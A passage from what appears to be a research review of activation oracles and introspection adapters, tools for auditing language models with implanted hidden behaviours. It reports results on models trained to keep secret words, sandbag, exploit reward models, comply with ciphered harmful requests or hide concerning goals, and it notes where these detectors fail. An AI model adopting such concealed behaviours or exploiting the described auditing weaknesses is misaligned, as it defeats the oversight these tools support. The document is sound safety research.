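The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B follows an encoded instruction that it has learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. But a simpler method worked better on this test. It starts a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and lets the model finish it.

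In Taboo, accuracy depended on which activations the oracle received. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with only the activation from the token where the assistant's turn begins. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model couldn't find the best token by comparing scores, because they wouldn't have the correct answers.

*Activation Oracles* warns that a correct answer may also come partly from the oracle's own reasoning. A Taboo model's activations might contain only "night" and "tides", and the oracle could guess "moon" from those. The guess would still be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the Taboo model had represented the word.

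#### More varied training

The researchers compared oracles trained on the system-prompt questions alone, on those plus the yes/no questions, and on both plus word prediction. The full set gave the best score in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. To test whether variety itself helps, they then fixed the total at 400,000 examples for Qwen3-8B. A mixture of all three kinds beat a mixture without word prediction on most measures, despite containing far fewer questions and answers. Training on the full million examples gave the best results.

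They also tried adding questions about SAE features, based on about 45,000 filtered labels, which cost roughly $1,000 to make. The results were mixed, and they left the questions out. These experiments were preliminary, but they give no reason to expect that training a model to label features will make it better at finding secrets.

#### Finding bad advice

*Activation Oracles* also includes a test on six models trained to give risky advice about money, extreme sports or medicine. The researchers run the original and the fine-tuned model on a harmless prompt, subtract one set of activations from the other, and ask the oracle to describe the difference. An agent reads the answers, may talk to both models, and guesses what the fine-tuning was about.

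The agent averaged 2 points out of 5, the same as with an existing tool that needs tuning for each task, and slightly more than with neither. A score of 2 requires roughly identifying the topic, such as finance, but not noticing that anything is wrong. The paper counts this as uncovering misalignment, which seems generous. Only one of the six models was noticeably misaligned outside its topic, so there was little else to find.

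### Training the oracle on the suspect

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tests oracles on Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B and finds that an oracle does worse if it trains on activations from the model it will audit. For models that had trained only on Taboo and readily gave clues, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for an oracle trained on activations from a model with a different secret word, and only 35% for one trained on activations from a model with the same word.

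A probe could still identify the word from activations inside the oracle, and switching off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely to appear in the answer. When a target had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but could find "moon", and the reverse held for a "moon" oracle.

A plausible explanation is that the word leaves a trace in every activation the oracle trains on, but none of the training questions are about it. The oracle can then lower its loss by learning to ignore the trace. This would be a serious problem for anyone auditing a model with a hidden goal, since the goal might also leave a trace in every activation. The evidence so far covers only five words in one model.

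The 94% for the Qwen models is also much higher than the 21% for Gemma, probably because the two tests differed. The Qwen models had no ordinary chat in their training, and the oracle read activations from their replies, some of which contained clues from which a person could have guessed the word.

### Improving the recipe

The original oracles often guess, and they did not learn to express uncertainty. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, asked them about Qwen3-32B's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems. A judge model classified 49.4% of the 77 answers as vague or generic. More specific answers were often wrong. When asked to predict the answer to a sum before the target model wrote it, the oracle repeatedly gave 10 or 12, including when the correct answer was −8369.

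The researchers also designed a test that the oracle could not pass by reading the nearby words. The target received either a complete problem or one with a fact missing, and the oracle read phrases that appeared word for word in both versions. Its answers were the same in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never identified the missing fact. However, when the researchers pushed the target very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

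Bauer and colleagues tried to fix these problems in Qwen3-8B. Their new questions about the target's reasoning brought the largest gain on AObench, but they made three other changes:

- For word prediction, the oracle trains on text that the target wrote itself instead of web pages and other chatbots' conversations. On its own, this raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.274.
- The oracle receives activations from five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, instead of one layer at a time. Among single layers, layer 22 of 36 worked best.
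- The injected vector is twice as strong.

Chance-adjusted specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucination got worse at first, because an oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong, but the score for avoiding it otherwise rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues describe the capability gains as marginal and the usability gains as substantial.

Part of the original oracle's poor reputation came from how it was scored. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On detecting flattery in the target's reasoning, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83, because it gave "Yes" a higher probability when that was the right answer. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC, on twenty prompts, and got 0.60. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*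 (2026) also guards against biased answers when asking an oracle whether a target believes it is in evaluation or deployment. It puts the options in both orders and compares the scores the oracle assigns to the two words.

Asking several times also helps. On Taboo, with a single activation as input, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, they had answers for 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were correct. An auditor would probably accept fewer answers in exchange for higher accuracy.

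Attempts to improve the oracle with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning mostly failed. Sometimes the oracle kept giving the same kind of answer, and sometimes it improved on one test but got worse on another. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the judge model, which couldn't reliably distinguish good answers about activations from bad ones. When a behaviour has been implanted, however, the judge can compare the answer with a known description.

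### One adapter for hundreds of models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, take advantage of this. They start with one model $M$, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and make many versions of it, each with its own LoRA adapter $\Delta_i$ that implants a known behaviour. For example, one version adds mistakes when a user asks it to fix spelling. They then train a single further adapter $A$ that has to work on all of them:

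$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y)}\Big[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual habits, $y$ is the correct first-person answer, and $\oplus$ means applying an adapter. Only $A$ changes during training. Since $A$ is the same for every version, it can't store the answer for any one of them and has to get it from what $\Delta_i$ does to the model.

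The model that has the habit answers the question itself, with both adapters running. Nobody extracts activations or inserts them into a prompt. Shenoy and colleagues leave open for later work whether the model has an advantage over an outside model in answering.

They built 682 models in eight categories. The categories include habits that appear only with a trigger, habits that appear rarely, harmful and harmless roles, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). To make a model, they usually told $M$ in a system prompt to behave in a certain way, kept the replies that complied, and fine-tuned $M$ on those replies without the system prompt. Some models never showed their habit in later tests, so their labels were arguably false, but leaving these models out made little difference.

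After this training, the adapter writes reports about models reserved for this step, and a judge scores each report from 1 to 10 against the true description. Preference optimisation then trains the adapter to favour reports that score at least 7 over reports that score at least two points lower, and to favour the true description over descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This made reports more accurate for both familiar and new categories.

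Very small adapters also work. In Qwen3-14B, one trained vector added at a single layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the untrained rate. A single vector was similarly enough for reporting injected concepts.

### From familiar habits to new ones

The adapters do well on new habits of the kinds they were trained on. On held-out models from the training categories, the rate of correct reports rose with model size, from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. The Taboo results for oracles are a slightly different case because the oracle never trained on secrets, but finding any one of twenty words is still a fairly uniform task.

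Getting models to report new kinds of behaviour is harder. Shenoy and colleagues tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have 14 concerning behaviours between them, such as covertly promoting Russia's interests, and were further trained not to confess. Using Qwen3-14B, they varied how many categories of behaviour the adapter was trained on. Going from one category to seven raised the success rate from 20.5% to 64.4% on held-out models with familiar kinds of behaviour. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

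The 70B model does considerably better. An investigating agent with access to its introspection adapter found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool and 44% using the best tool that reads a model's internals. The tools compared included activation oracles. The agent had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be right. The adapter's own answers described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

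Three other tests involve behaviour still further from the training data, and in each the adapter found part of the answer.

**Encrypted requests.** Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With five guesses per model, the method identified the problem 57.8% of the time on average, and at least once for seven of the nine. The adapter's answers described the models as too compliant but never mentioned a cipher. In the published example of a success, the top guess was a common hallucination about downplaying medical emergencies, and the correct answer came second.

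Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter on two sandbagging models from an earlier auditing game, in which ten detection methods had failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. The adapter, whose training included other sandbaggers, claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these two models, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models. The details it gave were usually wrong and copied from its training, such as needing a password for questions about current events. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless 70B models as a control and don't rule out that the adapter was responding to some incidental similarity.

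**Exploiting reward models.** A Llama version of the model with 52 reward-model biases reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 by generalising, without direct training on it. But none of its 100 answers mentioned the goal behind all of the biases, which was to score well with reward models. The adapter had been trained to report one behaviour per model, so it was not trained to connect several.

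### False reports

An adapter trained only on models with a hidden goal or trained-in behaviour tends to describe one even when a model has none. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives, especially on the original model, where many answers describe behaviours from the training set.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured this on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of them with no hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. The introspection adapter's hit rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but zero for one that switches entirely to French after a trigger. At least 99% of the second model's answers described a behaviour it didn't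 have. The adapter scored at or near 100% on two of the behaviours, and the published training script suggests both may have been in its training set.

Across all eight models, the hit rate averaged 39%, and 59% of answers were hallucinations. The original results for the 70B model may well be better, since model size matters so much. But changing only the settings used to fine-tune the target could take the adapter from near-perfect to almost useless, and an auditor would not normally know those settings.

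Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative trains a separate adapter for each suspect, using the suspect's fine-tuning data. They take the average difference between the suspect's activations on that data and on neutral prompts as a direction $v_\ell$ for each of several layers. While the model answers questions about itself, one part of the loss pulls its activations $h_\ell$ towards that direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \max\big(0,\ \eta - \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell)\big)$$

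where $L$ is the set of layers and $\eta$, usually 0.2, is the similarity at which the pull stops. Another part keeps the model describing its habit in plain English, since otherwise it may start replying in French instead of mentioning that it does so. The average hit rate was 66%, and hallucinations fell to 29% of answers, though human raters' labels put the reduction at a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7.

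The method is useful only if it reveals what the model learned, since anyone with the fine-tuning data could read it directly. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by training adapters for five stages of the French-switching model. The hit rate was at most 8% while the model hardly reacted to its trigger, and rose above 50% once the model had learned the behaviour, although the data was the same throughout.

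### Behaviour that nobody implanted

Developers would most like to know about a model's unintended habits and goals, which can arise when the effects of narrow training spread. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a model to put poison in some of its fish recipes, and it then also gave harmful advice on other topics when the prompt mentioned the sea. Their adapter sometimes got the model to report this broader tendency, for example in a remark about adding a dash of danger to its replies.

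Another model, trained on false answers to trivia questions, said in 420 of 500 answers that it tends to give false information. This result is less impressive because a person could say the same after reading the training data. Independent raters also accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge model had counted as describing a broad tendency. The method probably reveals some unplanned behaviour, but the counts are too high.

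Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, look at side effects in models that other people made for their own purposes. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, and for most of them nobody had decided in advance how safety should change. The correct answer therefore has to come from measurement again, this time of behaviour:

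$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0)$$

where $e_c$ is a model's average score for complying with harmful requests in category $c$, such as fraud or cyberattacks, $M_i$ is the fine-tuned model and $M_0$ the original. The model has to report whether it has become safer, riskier or neither.

Yoshida and colleagues compared an ordinary introspection adapter with their own, which receives each layer's original output separately from what fine-tuning adds to it. The table gives accuracy in percent on fine-tuned models that were not in the training data.

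| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer in training | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| Their adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

The new adapter scores 7 to 8 points higher than a constant answer in three of the four columns and about the same in the last. Its average F1 over the three answers in that column was 26.3, below the 31.3 for random guessing, so it was probably giving the same answer most of the time. The test set contained only about a tenth of the 213 models. These results are some evidence that models can learn to report unplanned changes in their behaviour, but the effect is small, and a probe is sometimes better for a simple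 verdict.

A behaviour can also be present in the original model before any fine-tuning, which leaves no version without it for comparison. Shenoy and colleagues imitated this by implanting a behaviour first, then training the introspection adapter on versions of that model without ever asking about the behaviour. For the two behaviours they tested, the model reported them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added afterwards. Without the adapter, it never reported either. Although the behaviours were implanted deliberately, the result is encouraging because nothing in the adapter's training marked them as unusual.

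Jakkli and colleagues studied a real example, Qwen3's refusal to speak openly about topics sensitive in China. The oracle could identify when the target was discussing such a topic, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation answered most questions about what the target was hiding equally well. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. Its training had apparently weakened its own censorship, so its answers were poor evidence about the target's censorship.

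All of these unplanned cases concern behaviour rather than a goal that arose by itself. Yoshida and colleagues could label their models because they could measure compliance with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Goals are harder to label this way because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model that always agrees with its user might have the goal of getting approval or a high reward-model score, or it might just have a habit of agreeing.
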